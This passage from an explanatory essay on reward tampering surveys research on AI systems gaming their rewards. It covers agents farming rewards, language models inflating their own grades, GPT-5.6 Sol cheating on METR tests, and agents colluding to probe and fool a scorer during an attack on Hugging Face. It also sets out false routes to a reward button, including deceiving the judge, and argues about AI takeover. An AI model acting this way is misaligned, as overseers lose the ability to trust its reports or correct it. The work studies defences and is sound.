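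Several other failures involved what Metoyer calls farming. An agent without the reset action can repeatedly drop the key and pick it up again, because each pick-up relieves its need to grasp. This exploits the rule for relieving needs without tampering with the signal. In DoorKey with normalisation, no agent farmed when needs grew slowly, but 18 of 20 did when needs grew by 1/30 a step. Farming didn't benefit the agents either, because their needs to explore and to open the door stayed high. In the fastest-growing version, the farmers finished with a negative total from the signal.

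Metoyer predicted that 12 of 20 agents would farm in KeyCorridor at the fastest growth rate, but none were farming by the end of training. A formula for how tempting the loop should be predicted that discounting the future more heavily would cut farming from 7 agents in 10 to 2 or fewer, but 7 in 10 still farmed. Metoyer then suspected that agents got stuck in the loop before they found the goal. Starting them in the goal's room early in training should have prevented that, but 10 of 20 farmed, compared with 9 without this change.

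So even someone who had complete control over two toy worlds and had seen the results of earlier rounds could not reliably predict when an agent would game the rule. The evidence for the effect of the reset action is much stronger, because the effect was very large and appeared in both tasks. But both tasks are small grids, and every run used PPO with nearly the same settings. One of those settings rewards varied behaviour. Since the failing agents behaved almost at random, a different value might change the outcome, but Metoyer didn't try one. A bug also hid door openings during the first episode of each training environment, and its effects are unknown.

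### Language models that set their own reward

The reward in Metoyer's tasks favoured solving them, but Africa and Ting studied a case where the reward favours taking over the reward signal, because the language model's grade for its own answer becomes its reward. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both small by current standards. The models had to tell whether a film review was positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise a news article in one sentence. An outside measure scored every answer. For the summaries this was ROUGE, which compares their wording with a reference summary's.

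The training had three versions. In the control version, the outside score was the reward. In the "honest" version, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect. In the self-grading version, the grade was the reward. The last two versions used the same instructions, so a difference between them should come from using the model's grade as the reward rather than from asking the model to grade itself.

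On the summaries, Llama's reward in the self-grading version rose to about 0.95 while the outside score stayed near 0.05. In the control version, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average outside score. Inflation reached about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the grade had no effect. Making the grade the reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92, and more than half of the inflation appeared without any incentive.

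Africa and Ting call the remaining 0.55 overconfidence, but some of it may come from the measure. A good summary can get a low ROUGE score because it uses different words from the reference, so a model that rated its work at 0.7 might not be overrating it. The models in the honest version barely inflated their grades on arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear.

When the grade was the reward, inflation on film reviews was about 0.20, far lower than on summaries. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make manipulation more attractive because honest work is less certain to be rewarded. But the reviews may simply have left less room for inflation. A model that gets 80% of them right can't inflate its average grade by more than 0.2, even if it always gives itself full marks, so the lower figure doesn't show that the model was more honest about reviews.

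Llama mostly abandoned the task, but Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting think a capable model might treat good work and high grades as two sources of reward that add up. But a correct answer earned nothing extra in the self-grading version, so Mistral may have just kept an ability it already had.

The experiment is a clear case of a model taking over its reward signal, but the designers had given the model control of it, and writing a higher number takes no ingenuity. It doesn't show whether a model would look for a hidden way to do the same thing. Africa and Ting also warn that ignoring the grade may not be enough with more capable models. A model that knows people will read its grades when deciding whether to release it could have a reason to inflate them even if it isn't rewarded for doing so.

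### Does small cheating lead to larger cheating?

Africa and Ting's models had access to their reward from the start. In 2024, *Sycophancy to subterfuge*, by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether a model would progress to tampering with its reward from milder forms of gaming. Its models are now old enough that the work is mainly of historical interest. Metoyer summarises the result as showing that language models trained on tasks they can game may go on to tamper with their own reward.

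Turner argues that training can't directly reinforce an action the agent has never taken. If cheating generalises, though, a model that has been rewarded for other forms of cheating might try the button without having discovered it in training. Keeping the button out of reach until the end would then give less protection than Turner hoped.

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, from November 2025, reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests. The model cheated by attacking either the rule or the test, depending on how it got its pass. The later misbehavior earned it no reward.

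Other researchers have looked for gaming without training for it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of classic safety tests into text so that language models could play them. Each test has an observed reward and a hidden score that measures what the designer wants. The prompts described the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves, but not the goal.

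In the Tomato Watering test, the agent can affect how the tomatoes look as well as whether they get water. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41, which suggests that it misled the judge, at least in part. But an agent that fully exploited the flaw could have reached an observed reward of about 55, so GPT-5-mini either barely exploited it or did so partly by accident.

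In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini gamed the rule by stepping back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly, much like OpenAI's boat in the lagoon. Like Metoyer's farmers, it failed at the task and also got less reward than it would have by racing. Its observed reward was 9.43, while a Qwen model that completed laps got 24.07.

These results are harder to interpret because the models weren't told the goal and may have missed it for that reason alone. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling another Qwen model to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from about −9 to 22, still well short of the 48 that the best model reached without instructions. They conclude that unclear instructions aren't the main cause of the gap, but the gain of about 31 points suggests that they are a large part of it for this model.

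A good score can also mislead. A Qwen model did very well on a test of whether an agent resists being switched off, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off switch for an object to collect and had walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. That reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. They think the models were too competent at the start, because a model that can already earn a fair reward settles into its first workable approach before it finds a better one.

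Metoyer regards this as the closest parallel to the DoorKey failures. In both studies the agents did not reach behaviour that would have served the designer. The parallel isn't exact, because in one of Çağatan and Zhao's tests the unsafe route earns more of the training reward. Better learning would therefore make the problem worse in that test, but would solve the task in DoorKey.

### Cheating by recent models

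All these experiments use small worlds or fairly weak models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, met the same problem in June while measuring the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, measured in hours of skilled human work, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. Here the reward button is a pass on a task, which is meant to show that the model can do the work.

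Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In some runs, for example, Sol obtained information about the expected answer that it was not supposed to have. Most of this looks like gaming the rule, since the scorer recorded a genuine match with the answer, but Sol hadn't done the work the match was meant to show.

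METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the attempts as successes raises it to more than 270 hours. METR also tried excluding them, which gave 71 hours but removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate was 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, because each rests on a different guess about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes assumes it could. METR believes Sol isn't far beyond other leading models, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

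METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was open, because if OpenAI's monitoring catches this much, it would probably catch more dangerous tendencies too. METR says it might worry more if a later model cheated much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, but it means that the amount of cheating detected wouldn't establish whether a model is dangerous. METR also warns that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

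In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it or tamper with it, and less to steal the answers.

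Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. As in the Outcome Pump example of the hopeless fire, the button could be pressed only without the goal being achieved. The agents tried to mislead the judge and interfere with it, but they never found a general way to do either during the period that Wijk and colleagues studied.

They also wrongly believed that the judge would check how they had reached their answers, and they put a great deal of effort into getting past this check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put it in place. Like the agents Cohen imagined, they formed hypotheses about the source of their reward and tested them. But they held on to a false hypothesis, and their tests sometimes led to large losses, whereas Cohen had expected the losses to be small.

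Some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent that wanted only to pass its own task wouldn't do. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents expected the shared research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter account with the same title, reports that learning how the scorer worked was the most common reason for joining the attack, and that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

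These findings about motives rest on the agents' written reasoning, which is imperfect evidence. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on AI systems to read them, although they say those systems are often unreliable. They didn't study how training had produced the behavior.

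## Guarding the button and its price

The hospital could keep the doctor's press as the machine's target and try to make false presses too difficult or not worthwhile. The machine can get a false press by deceiving or coercing the doctor, by pressing the button itself, or by forging the signal that a press sends. Most guards block only some of these routes, and several also make honest work less rewarding.

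### What each guard blocks

Locking the button in a room the machine can't enter stops the machine from pressing it. The lock doesn't protect the wire outside the room or the program that records the press, so the hospital has to secure those separately. Byrnes imagines an extreme version where the operators keep cryptographic reward tokens in an underground bunker with security cameras and no network connection. He expects that even this would only delay a catastrophe. Somebody still decides when to hand over a token, and the machine can try to manipulate that person.

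Basing a self-grading language model's reward on an outside score is like locking the button. Africa and Ting conclude that this removes the immediate incentive for models of the size they tested to inflate their grades. But the model may then learn to fool the source of the outside score. For example, it might learn to guess the reference summary's phrases without summarising the article any better.

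The hospital may also need to hide the score. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) studied agents that can see a measure of their reward, such as a bank balance or a dashboard of business targets. They found that reinforcement learning can make an agent neglect its real task to chase the displayed reward, even in domains outside its training. A hospital that locks up the button but shows a running count of presses on a ward screen might train the machine to pursue the count.

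A secret code stops a machine that can reach the keypad but doesn't know the code. If the code has six digits and the keypad accepts ten guesses a second, the machine will find it in about 14 hours on average. If the keypad locks after five wrong guesses, the machine's chance of guessing the code falls to 5 in a million. But a machine that can watch the doctor type doesn't need to guess. It could also replay the code down the wire, unless the code changes each time and the receiving program rejects old ones. Changing the code gives some protection against forgery, but none against a machine that can rewrite the receiving program. A long password worked on the Outcome Pump because the device never searched for it, whereas the hospital's machine can search for the code or persuade the doctor to type it.

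The hospital could require several separate signals, such as the doctor's press, a blood test and a second doctor's opinion. Suppose a given trick has a 1 in 10 chance of fooling each of them. If those chances are independent, the trick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling all three. But a drug that hides the disease might fool all of them at once. If half of the 1 in 10 chance comes from tricks like that, the chance of fooling all three is about 5%, or 50 times as high. The machine would also be rewarded for finding such tricks.

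Extra signals make it harder for the machine to get a reward by pressing one button or forging one message. They give no protection if the machine can reach a single program that combines them. They also make honest work less rewarding. If a reward requires three signals, and each independently recognises a real cure 90% of the time, all three recognise it only 73% of the time, so about a quarter of real cures earn nothing.

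Charging for each press doesn't physically block any of the routes. In Metoyer's grid world, a large enough charge stopped agents from overusing a reset action, but that action was separate from the goal, so the charge applied only to the shortcut. In the hospital, the button is also pressed after a real cure. A charge of 0.1 cuts the reward from 1 to 0.9 whether the patient is well or not, so it can't make curing her the better choice. It would deter a machine that pressed hundreds of times for one patient, but so would a limit of one press per patient. A machine that forged the signal might also be able to forge the record of charges.

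Delayed inspection, as in Byrnes's year-long wait before pressing the button, can expose a false press by any of the three routes, provided the inspector examines the patient rather than the log. If a faked recovery has an 80% chance of passing each monthly inspection, it has only about a 7% chance of lasting a year. But the inspector is also a judge, whom the machine has a year to deceive or threaten. The delay also doesn't help a patient who dies before the year is over.

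A delay hinders honest work too. If the machine values a reward 1% less for each week it has to wait, a cure that earns its reward after a year is worth only 59% as much. Training is also slower, because the machine has to work out which of a year's decisions led to the reward. The delay also rules out using a short-sighted machine, which would have been less likely to seize the button. *Notes on technical alignment via human like social drives* makes a related argument that an AI that ruthlessly pursues people's approval will try to convince them if it wants them to be pleased in the short term, but will try to take over the world and brainwash them if it wants them to be pleased in the long term.

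### When the guards stop working

A guard works only if it changes which option is cheapest for the machine. Write g for the machine's cost of achieving the goal, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ for its costs of getting a press by each of the false routes. The machine has a reason to do the work only if

g < min(c₁, c₂, c₃),

and only if g is also less than the press is worth to it. These costs include effort and the loss the machine expects if someone catches it. The table uses invented costs for a press worth 100.

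| What the machine does | No guards | With guards | Same guards, abler machine | Same guards, harder illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cures the patient | 20 | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| Presses the button itself | 5 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Forges the signal | 10 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Deceives the doctor | 15 | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| Cheapest option | Press the button | Cure | Deceive the doctor | Deceive the doctor |

Without guards, the machine presses the button itself. If the hospital locks only the button, the machine forges the signal, which takes 10 units of effort. If the hospital also secures the signal, the machine deceives the doctor, which takes 15 units, still less than the 20 needed for a cure. The machine works on a cure only once pressing the button, forging the signal and deceiving the doctor each take more than 20 units, so the hospital could spend a great deal on locks without changing how many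 patients recover.

Suppose that deceiving the doctor takes a machine 15 units of effort, and that later inspections give the hospital a 1 in 2 chance of catching it and imposing a penalty of 50. The inspections add an expected penalty of 25, which raises the total for deception from 15 to 40. A more capable machine deceives the doctor with an effort of 6 and has only a 4% chance of being caught, so its total is 8. It is also better at medicine and needs half as much effort for a cure, but its total for deception has fallen by four fifths, so it deceives the doctor. If that total had fallen only to 12, the machine would still have cured the patient. A more capable machine therefore defeats the guards only if its total for deception falls faster than the effort it needs for honest work.

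Nobody knows whether guarding the button or getting past its security will become easier faster. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes says that assuming good security leaves out the many ways an AI's strategies could change as it learns, has new ideas or invents new technology. A lock that is hard for the machine to break today may be much easier to get past once it has thought of another way in.

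The guards can also fail because the task is harder, even if the machine hasn't changed. In the last column, the illness is so hard to treat that deception has the lowest cost, although the guards are as strong as before. If the patient is incurable, the machine gains from any false route that costs less than 100. Impossible tasks had this effect on many of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident. Designers who test a guard on easy tasks may therefore overestimate how well it will work on hard ones, which are often the reason for using a machine.

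The machine's choice depends on how hard it believes each option to be. Those same agents tried hard to get past a check that apparently didn't exist. A machine that underestimates a guard may attack it and fail, which could still do a lot of damage.

### The judge as the last route

Even if the hospital secures the button, the wire and the program, it still has to let the doctor press the button. Yudkowsky and Matthew Barnett argued about judges like the doctor in 2024, in the comments under *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*.

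Barnett was replying to Yudkowsky's new note on the essay. He asked readers to imagine a function that reliably rates how good a state of the world is, and that people could inspect and use in practice. He argued that designers would then only have to make an AI care about this function, which they could connect directly to the AI, instead of something as complex as human values. He thought language models had already brought designers closer to having such a function.

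Yudkowsky answered that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly, because the function has to exist as something physical, such as a person pressing a button. An AI that experimented to find out what "really" controlled the button would discover that drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button would work. He also said that nobody knows how to make an AI pursue a chosen aim, even with a perfect function.

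Barnett thought this assumed that the AI would succeed in hacking or deceiving its supervisor. He expected supervisors to judge an AI's work accurately and stay in control almost all the time. He argued that judging work tends to be easier than doing it, and that people can use tools with no aims of their own to help evaluate and monitor an AI. He also guessed that Yudkowsky's past predictions on this subject would have done worse than those of more optimistic researchers. Yudkowsky declined to argue the point there because he thought it had no bearing on what he claimed in his 2007 essay.

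Barnett claimed both that judges can be accurate and that they can stay in control. Only the second claim answers Yudkowsky, because his example assumes a perfect function. A doctor who never misjudges a patient's health can still press the button if someone threatens her family. Another commenter narrowed the disagreement further, saying that machines can already compute very complex functions and that the main difficulty is making one of those functions serve as the AI's values.

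The case for accurate judges is strong when the result is easy to see. Byrnes, who doesn't expect the button to stay safe, points out that people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. Judges have also held up fairly well against recent systems. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face found no general way to fool their scorer in the period investigators studied.

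There is less reason for confidence when work is harder to judge. METR could detect cheating but couldn't measure how capable Sol was. The Hugging Face investigators used AI tools much as Barnett had suggested, but said the tools were often unreliable. Africa and Ting's models overrated their summaries much more than their arithmetic even when they had nothing to gain, though an imperfect outside measure may explain part of the gap. Byrnes gives a plan for making AI safe as an example of work too hard to judge. One reader replied that in many fields judging a solution is much easier than finding one, and that researchers could hardly develop good taste if it weren't.

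That reply is true of many problems, but it assumes that nobody is choosing the mistakes. Suppose a judge catches 99% of wrong answers and the judge's errors are independent. If a machine generates 500 wrong answers, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one would pass. If the machine can also predict the judge's verdicts, it can submit only an answer that will pass. So a judge who catches most ordinary mistakes may do badly against a machine that searches for the judge's blind spots. Better tools would help if they removed many of those blind spots, but the machine could search for the tools' blind spots too.

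Barnett's view is therefore plausible for current systems on work that people can check. Judges remained reliable in 2026, but the AIs they faced had no realistic way to drug or kidnap them, so this is little evidence about how judges would fare against machines that could do either.

### Paying the machine whatever it does

In the hardest case in the table, the machine gains 60 by deceiving the doctor and only 10 by curing the patient. The hospital could reward it with 65 for admitting that it can't cure her, which would make honesty the best option. The machine would still treat easier patients, whose cures gain it 80. But it would give up on anyone whose cure gained it less than 65, including patients it would otherwise have treated.

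*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, goes further and proposes that developers give an AI almost anything it wants that is cheap to provide, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. If the AI wants a high score from its grader, they can give it one. If it wants a training update, they can compute the update without applying it to the model that does the work. Computing an update for every output would add about 70% to the cost of running the model, which might still be acceptable for some important work.

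The argument compares such an AI to a hungry dog. The dog obeys the trainer as long as obedience is the best way to get food. If it's out of the trainer's sight or finds a spilled bag of food, hunger makes it less obedient. Similarly, an AI that wants a high score may do good work when people can check it and cheat when they can't. A well-fed dog has less reason to steal, though it may also be less interested in the trainer's treats.

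Redwood contrasts this with a scenario by Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, in which developers catch some of an AI's misbehaviour and penalise it during training. The training makes the AI more patient and better at avoiding detection, until the developers no longer see any misbehaviour. The AI eventually seizes control to get its rewards. If the developers had been giving it those rewards all along, it would have had much less to gain by taking over.

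The calculation is simple. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI and a failed one is worth 0. The developers promise a payment worth U, and the AI gives probability b to their keeping the promise. It has no reason to attempt a takeover while its chance of success, p, satisfies

p < U × b.

If U is 0.99 and b is 0.9, a takeover is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above about 89%. An AI that expected only 0.4 from honest work would attempt a takeover if the chance were above 40%. But if it thought the developers were as likely to break their promise as keep it, the promised reward would raise the threshold only to about 50%. Developers therefore need a record of keeping such promises, including in experiments where breaking them would be convenient.

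A sufficiently powerful AI could be more than 89% sure of winning, so Redwood doesn't offer this as a permanent solution. A weaker AI might also overestimate its chances, and Redwood thinks overconfidence is plausibly common in current systems.

The company must also be able to satisfy the AI's other unintended aims without giving up much. It can easily provide a high score, but if it gives the AI influence over the models it relies on, it could lose control of its own research. Redwood gives the example of an AI whose motives are 90% a desire for rewards that are easy to provide and 10% a desire for power. Once the AI has its rewards, the desire for power drives nearly everything it does, although it still has a strong reason not to get caught. Giving such an AI the rewards could therefore be worse than withholding them.

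The developers also have to find out what the AI wants. Redwood suggests offering it a choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99% chance of the thing it wants most that developers can easily provide, then adjusting the payment until the AI has no clear preference between them. Redwood's post describes a simple trial on Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model mostly denied having preferences of its own. In one of two attempts it reluctantly accepted a donation to charity, and in the other it rejected both options. This is weak evidence that it had no such preferences, since a model might deny wanting reward because it thinks developers would disapprove.

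Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a test that could help show whether a model is pursuing the grader's approval or the intended objective. The test uses training on synthetic documents to change what the model believes the grader rewards, then checks whether the model's behaviour follows the new belief.

Developers might instead train the AI to want something that is easy to provide. *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* proposes making an AI care about how long a tungsten cube stays on the desk of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Later years would count for less, so that half of the total value came from the first three. Handing out rewards might interfere with training or work, but leaving a cube on a desk wouldn't. However, according to the post, AIs will probably crave reward anyway, in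 which case the cube would only add another desire.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes making use of the desire for reward instead. Developers would train an AI to want a good score on its current task, so that any cheating that training encouraged would come from this desire. When they released the AI, they would satisfy the desire by telling it that its score was already perfect. The plan works only if the AI also has good motives to guide it once this desire is satisfied.

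*Early stage empirical work on spillway motivations* tested this with Llama 3.3 70B, a language model. The researchers first taught the model about a character that wanted high scores and showed it examples of that character reasoning. They then trained it on programming problems with one faulty test each, so a correct program would fail, but the model could pass by writing the expected answers into its code. When they told the model, on new problems, that it would score 1 whatever it did, it cheated less than it had in training. Without the examples of reasoning, it cheated as much as in training.

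The result is encouraging but preliminary. The researchers set aside only ten problems for evaluation, and the instructions differed between training and testing. Commenters pointed out that the model might have cheated less because the new instructions didn't resemble the old ones. They asked for a comparison in which only a few words of the instructions changed.

The main drawback of rewarding the machine whatever it does is that the reward no longer motivates the work. If the hospital gives it 99 out of 100 in advance, the machine can gain at most 1 more by curing the patient and must give up 20 to do it. It can also gain at most 1 by deceiving the doctor, and must give up 40, so the reward gives it no reason to do either. It will treat the patient only if it has some other motive, such as concern for her. Redwood hopes that satisfying the AI's desire for reward would let such motives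 guide it, especially in work that people can't check well, where a desire for a high score does the most harm.

But reward may keep an AI trying after its code has failed the tests ten times. Without it, the AI might do sloppier work or stop early. If the AI doesn't mind effort, a small bonus for good work could help, since even the last 1% of reward would be worth having. Redwood also thinks a little extra training could restore the lost effort. That training might teach the AI to care more about the bonus and less about the guaranteed reward, which would give it a reason to go after the button again.

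## Treating the press as evidence about the goal

Even with locks, inspections and advance payments, the machine's goal is still the press or the reward that follows it. Several researchers have tried to change that goal. Their machine pursues the patient's health, which it can't observe directly, and uses the doctor's press only as evidence about whether the patient is well, much as a doctor uses a blood test.

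### How much a press is worth as evidence

Suppose the machine has treated a patient and thinks there is a 30% chance that she is well. It knows that the doctor presses for 95% of well patients and, by mistake, for 5% of ill ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(well | press) = (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.285 / 0.32,

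or about 89%. If the doctor doesn't press, the chance falls to about 2%.

If the machine presses the button itself, a press is certain whether the patient is well or ill, so 0.95 and 0.05 both become 1, and the chance stays at 0.3. The machine has learned nothing about the patient's health and hasn't improved it, so it has gained nothing by its own standard.

Deceiving the doctor is hardly better. If giving patients a stimulant leads her to press for 90% of those who are still ill, a press raises the chance that a patient is well only to about 31%.

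An honest examination leaves the machine's estimate at 30% on average. The machine expects a press 32% of the time, and 0.32 × 89% plus 0.68 × 2% is about 30%. It still has a reason to want the examination, because it can stop treatment after a press and try another drug if there is no press. A false press would make that information unreliable.

All this depends on the machine knowing how the press came about. For example, the mixture of painkillers and stimulants earned 99 presses in 100 and cured 5 patients. A machine that assumed the doctor was wrong about only 5% of ill patients, whatever they had taken, would conclude that the mixture cured practically everyone. It would then repeat the original failure by giving the mixture to the next patient, this time with no intent to deceive, because it would be as mistaken as the doctor.

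Capable systems can misunderstand their judges, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

### A learner that still tampers

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) takes its general idea from Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey's agent tries to maximise the true utility function, a rule that gives every state of the world a value, but it doesn't know which function is the true one and must learn this from its observations. The hospital would supply a range of candidate definitions of health instead of a single one, with a starting probability for each and a rule for how observations change those probabilities.

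Everitt and Hutter thought the existing proposals were often vague, so they worked out a simple version in which the observations are rewards. It fails at first. Suppose a patient can walk again but is in constant pain. The machine assigns equal probability to the doctor counting this patient as healthy, with a value of 1, or as ill, with a value of 0. If it treats the patient and leaves the button alone, it expects a value of 0.5. If it also rigs the log so that a press always registers, it will receive a reward of 1 and update to certainty that the doctor counts such patients as healthy. It therefore rigs the log, because it expects a value of 1 from doing so.

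The same thing happens in every case. Write C(u | s, r) for the probability that the machine gives to candidate u after seeing reward r in state s. Then

Σ C(u | s, r) × u(s) = r,

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Seeing r rules out every candidate that gives s some other value, so the average of those that remain must be r. This learner therefore ranks its actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does. Its mistake is to read every reward it observes as the judge's own verdict, including the rewards it forged.

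Everitt and Hutter fix this by restricting the agent's actions. The agent makes two predictions about its reward, one of what its sensors will register and one of what the candidate definitions imply. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state that could result. After honest treatment, both predictions put the chance of a press at 50%. With a rigged log, the sensor prediction rises to 100% while the other stays at 50%, so the agent may not rig the log. Under this restriction, the agent's calculation no longer includes the reward and depends only on the state of the world and the current probabilities of the candidate definitions.

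They compare the principle to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. A tampering agent is like someone who looks into the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

This approach spares designers from listing the ways of tampering or finding out from inside the machine whether it believes it has tampered. They do have to choose starting probabilities that make the two predictions agree whenever nobody has tampered, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do that reliably. Their proof also covers only a single action and a single reward, and assumes that rewards are accurate unless the agent interferes. If the hospital's doctor missed tumours, the machine could learn that having a tumour counts as being well.

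### Rewarding what the machine believes

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes another approach, which Everitt and colleagues analyse under the name of belief-based rewards. The agent condenses everything it has seen and done into a belief state, such as a probability for each condition the patient might be in. The reward function takes this belief state as its input instead of the latest camera picture. If the agent tapes a photograph of a healthy patient over its lens, its belief state accounts for that action and still represents the patient as ill, so the reward stays low.

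This would defeat the delusion box, as long as the reward function reads the beliefs correctly. The machine might at first store 90% confidence that the patient is well as (0.9, 0.1), but after further training store the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old format would then reward the machine for believing the patient was ill.

In a large neural network, nobody may know which of the millions of numbers stand for the patient's health, or whether any do. The hospital then has to find health inside the machine instead of defining it. If it picks the wrong numbers, the machine has a reason to reach belief states that the reward function wrongly counts as good health. Everitt and colleagues argue that the beliefs should be interpretable in principle, since a suitably designed agent has no reason to scramble them.

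The machine must also keep track of the patient's health. A model that learns by predicting its observations need not represent a hidden tumour unless some possible observation would reveal it, so the hospital still needs a scan or a biopsy that could show whether the tumour is there. The reward function can encourage the machine to use one by giving reward only when recovery is clear from the belief state.

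### Learning what a person wants

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a person and a machine share a goal, but only the person knows it, so the machine infers it from what the person does. The machine can't change the person's wishes by rewriting a log. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, its only reason to influence the person's reports is to make them more informative. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, an agent of this kind goes to the user as soon as it can if it knows the user's correction is trustworthy.

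To infer anything, the machine needs to know how likely the doctor would be to act as she does under each possible goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest treating the person as roughly rational, so that the chance of an action is proportional to

e^(β × value of the action to her),

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. Suppose that pressing for a well patient is worth 1 more to the doctor than not pressing, and that pressing for an ill patient is worth 1 less. With β = 3, she presses for about 95% of well patients and 5% of ill ones, the same figures as in the first calculation.

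The formula breaks down if the machine threatens her family. Pressing is then her best choice whatever state the patient is in, but the formula still treats the press as a considered verdict. The machine never observes her true goal, so it can't check the formula against it. The designers have to get the formula right in advance, including for reports the machine has corrupted. Everitt and Hutter add that a simple learner of this kind may have an incentive to alter its own sensors so that the evidence points to a goal that is easier to satisfy.

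Even with the right formula, an agent that seeks more information can cause harm. Everitt and colleagues mention one that interrogates its user by force. With a wrong formula, the agent could also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

Another version uses the instructions the doctor would have given if the machine had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as waiting beside her. The machine's actual actions can't change those hypothetical instructions, so it gains nothing by manipulating her. It also learns how she responds from experience, so the designers don't have to write a formula for her behaviour. But if she notices a side effect of the drug it chose and tells it to stop, the machine might ignore her, because she wouldn't have given that instruction if it had only waited.

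An assistant can also change what its user wants. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings and gets him hooked on games. His preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, so the ratings go up. The assistant could also persuade him that the jobs it does well are the important ones, or that he shouldn't trust sources that criticise it. In each case he gives every rating himself and means it, so an assistant that treats the ratings as evidence may correctly conclude that he is satisfied.

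An assistant that serves whatever preferences the user ends up with has a reason to make him easy to please. Kumar and colleagues remove that reason by defining the true goal by the preferences he would ideally have had before any manipulation. But someone has to decide what counts as manipulation, since ordinary information can also change what a user wants. For example, he may give up a hobby after learning that it damages his hearing.

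### Judging the future by today's rule

Everitt and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with a way to stop an agent from wanting to rewrite its reward function. An ordinary agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive, and each reward depends on the function in force at the time. Write Θₜ for that function at step t, Sₜ for the state of the world, and Θₖ for the function in force now. Schmidhuber's change replaces

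Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) with Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

Suppose today's function gives 1 for each well patient, and the machine considers replacing it with one that always gives the maximum. Today's function would still give nothing for a ward full of ill patients, whatever the new function gave, so the machine has no reason to make the change. Byrnes used similar reasoning to argue that an agent that wants the button pressed needn't want to short the wire.

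But the machine might also resist corrections. Suppose the hospital finds that its function wrongly excludes people who live happily with a chronic illness. A machine that considers how a new function would change its later behaviour will try to keep the old one, because the new behaviour scores worse under the old function. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, where the first function is wrong, this agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

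The designers can instead make the agent plan as though it would always follow its current function. It then has no reason to prevent or cause a change to that function. In the grid, it doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it gathers the diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect a good function from an accident. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether accidents or mistaken functions are the greater danger. An agent that doesn't plan for corrections can also waste effort, for example by carrying rocks into the goal area and later carrying them out.

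This works only if the function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

The larger problem for the hospital is that today's function may count presses, in which case a future full of forged presses scores very well. Schmidhuber's change protects the function but not the information it uses, so Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the change with belief-based rewards. The hospital would still have to write a function that determines from the machine's beliefs whether a patient is well.

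### Questioning the genie

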